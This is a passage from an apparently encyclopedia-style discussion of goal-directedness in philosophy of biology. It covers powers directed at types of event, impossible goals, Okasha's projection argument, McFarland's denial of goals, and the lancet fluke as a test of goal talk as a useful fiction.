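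There is also an old puzzle about how anything can be directed at what never happens. The philosopher D. M. Armstrong objected that a sugar lump never put in water would have to point to something that does not exist. Tugby answers that the lump is directed at dissolving as a type of event, not at any particular instance of it. He holds that such types exist even without instances, a view that goes back to Plato, but acknowledges that many other believers in powers do not accept this.

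Impossible goals are harder still. Ehring imagined a man trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light, which the laws of physics forbid. If powers can only be for what is possible, the man has a goal without the corresponding power. Tugby suggests that his view of types might allow powers for some outcomes that the laws of nature forbid. Another option, which he traces to Scheffler, is to treat intentional action as a separate form of goal-directedness. He calls the result "somewhat disunified", and it would bring him close to the view that there are two concepts.

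### Projection and useful fictions

It is also possible that people read goals into nature. The phrase "may be interpreted" in the 1943 definition by Rosenblueth and colleagues already left room for this idea. Okasha gives three reasons for doubting that goal-directedness is a natural kind:

1. Biologists do not use "goal-directed" as a technical term, and most of them seldom use it at all, whereas they constantly refer to functions.
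2. The class is very mixed. It includes processes as different as the growth of embryos and the running of engines.
3. Psychological studies suggest that people tend from an early age to see intentions and purposes where there are none.

Okasha therefore suggests that these processes may have nothing in common except that they remind people of somebody aiming at a goal. Woodfield required the inner cause of such a process to be like wanting, whereas Okasha's suggestion requires only that people react to the process in this way.

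Okasha's point about vocabulary carries little weight by itself, as he recognizes, because a biologist can attribute a goal without using the word "goal", for example by writing that a salmon swims upstream *to reach* its natal stream.

A stronger reason for doubt is that the class of goal-directed processes is so mixed. Okasha goes too far in holding that explaining any one of these processes sheds no light on the rest. Rosenblueth and colleagues used the likeness between an overshooting machine and a patient's swinging hand to suggest what the cerebellum does, and engineers can use the same equations for feedback in a furnace and in an animal. But such similarities cover only part of the class. They don't help explain the alchemist's search, and they help only a little in explaining how a tadpole becomes a frog.

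The evidence of bias shows that people attribute goals too often, but it does not show that every attribution is mistaken. People also see faces in clouds, which is no reason to doubt that people have faces. The bias does make it risky to treat intuitions about marbles and embryos as data, as most writers in this debate did. That risk equally weakens the case for a natural kind and the counterexamples on which the no-core argument depends.

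Very few people have denied goals altogether, but the ethologist David McFarland argued in 1989 that even human behaviour is not really goal-directed and that natural selection has given us the illusion that it is. Okasha suggests that McFarland argued this because he doubted that mental representations exist. That doubt does not come from the failures of the definitions, and most people would find it much harder to accept than an imperfect definition.

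A milder view is that talk of goals can be useful even when it is not literally true. Evolutionary biologists often describe an animal as if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible, and treat finding food, keeping warm and mating as steps towards that goal. Okasha defends this practice on the grounds that it depends on a real fact about the animal, namely that its traits evolved because they contribute to the same overall result. He calls this unity of purpose.

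An organism's behaviour does not always serve a single goal. A parasite called the lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Most of the ant's behaviour still helps it to survive and reproduce, but the climbing does not, and a biologist who assumed that everything the ant does serves one goal would misunderstand the climbing. So even if the ant's goals are only a useful fiction, facts about the ant and the fluke determine which behaviour the fiction helps to explain.
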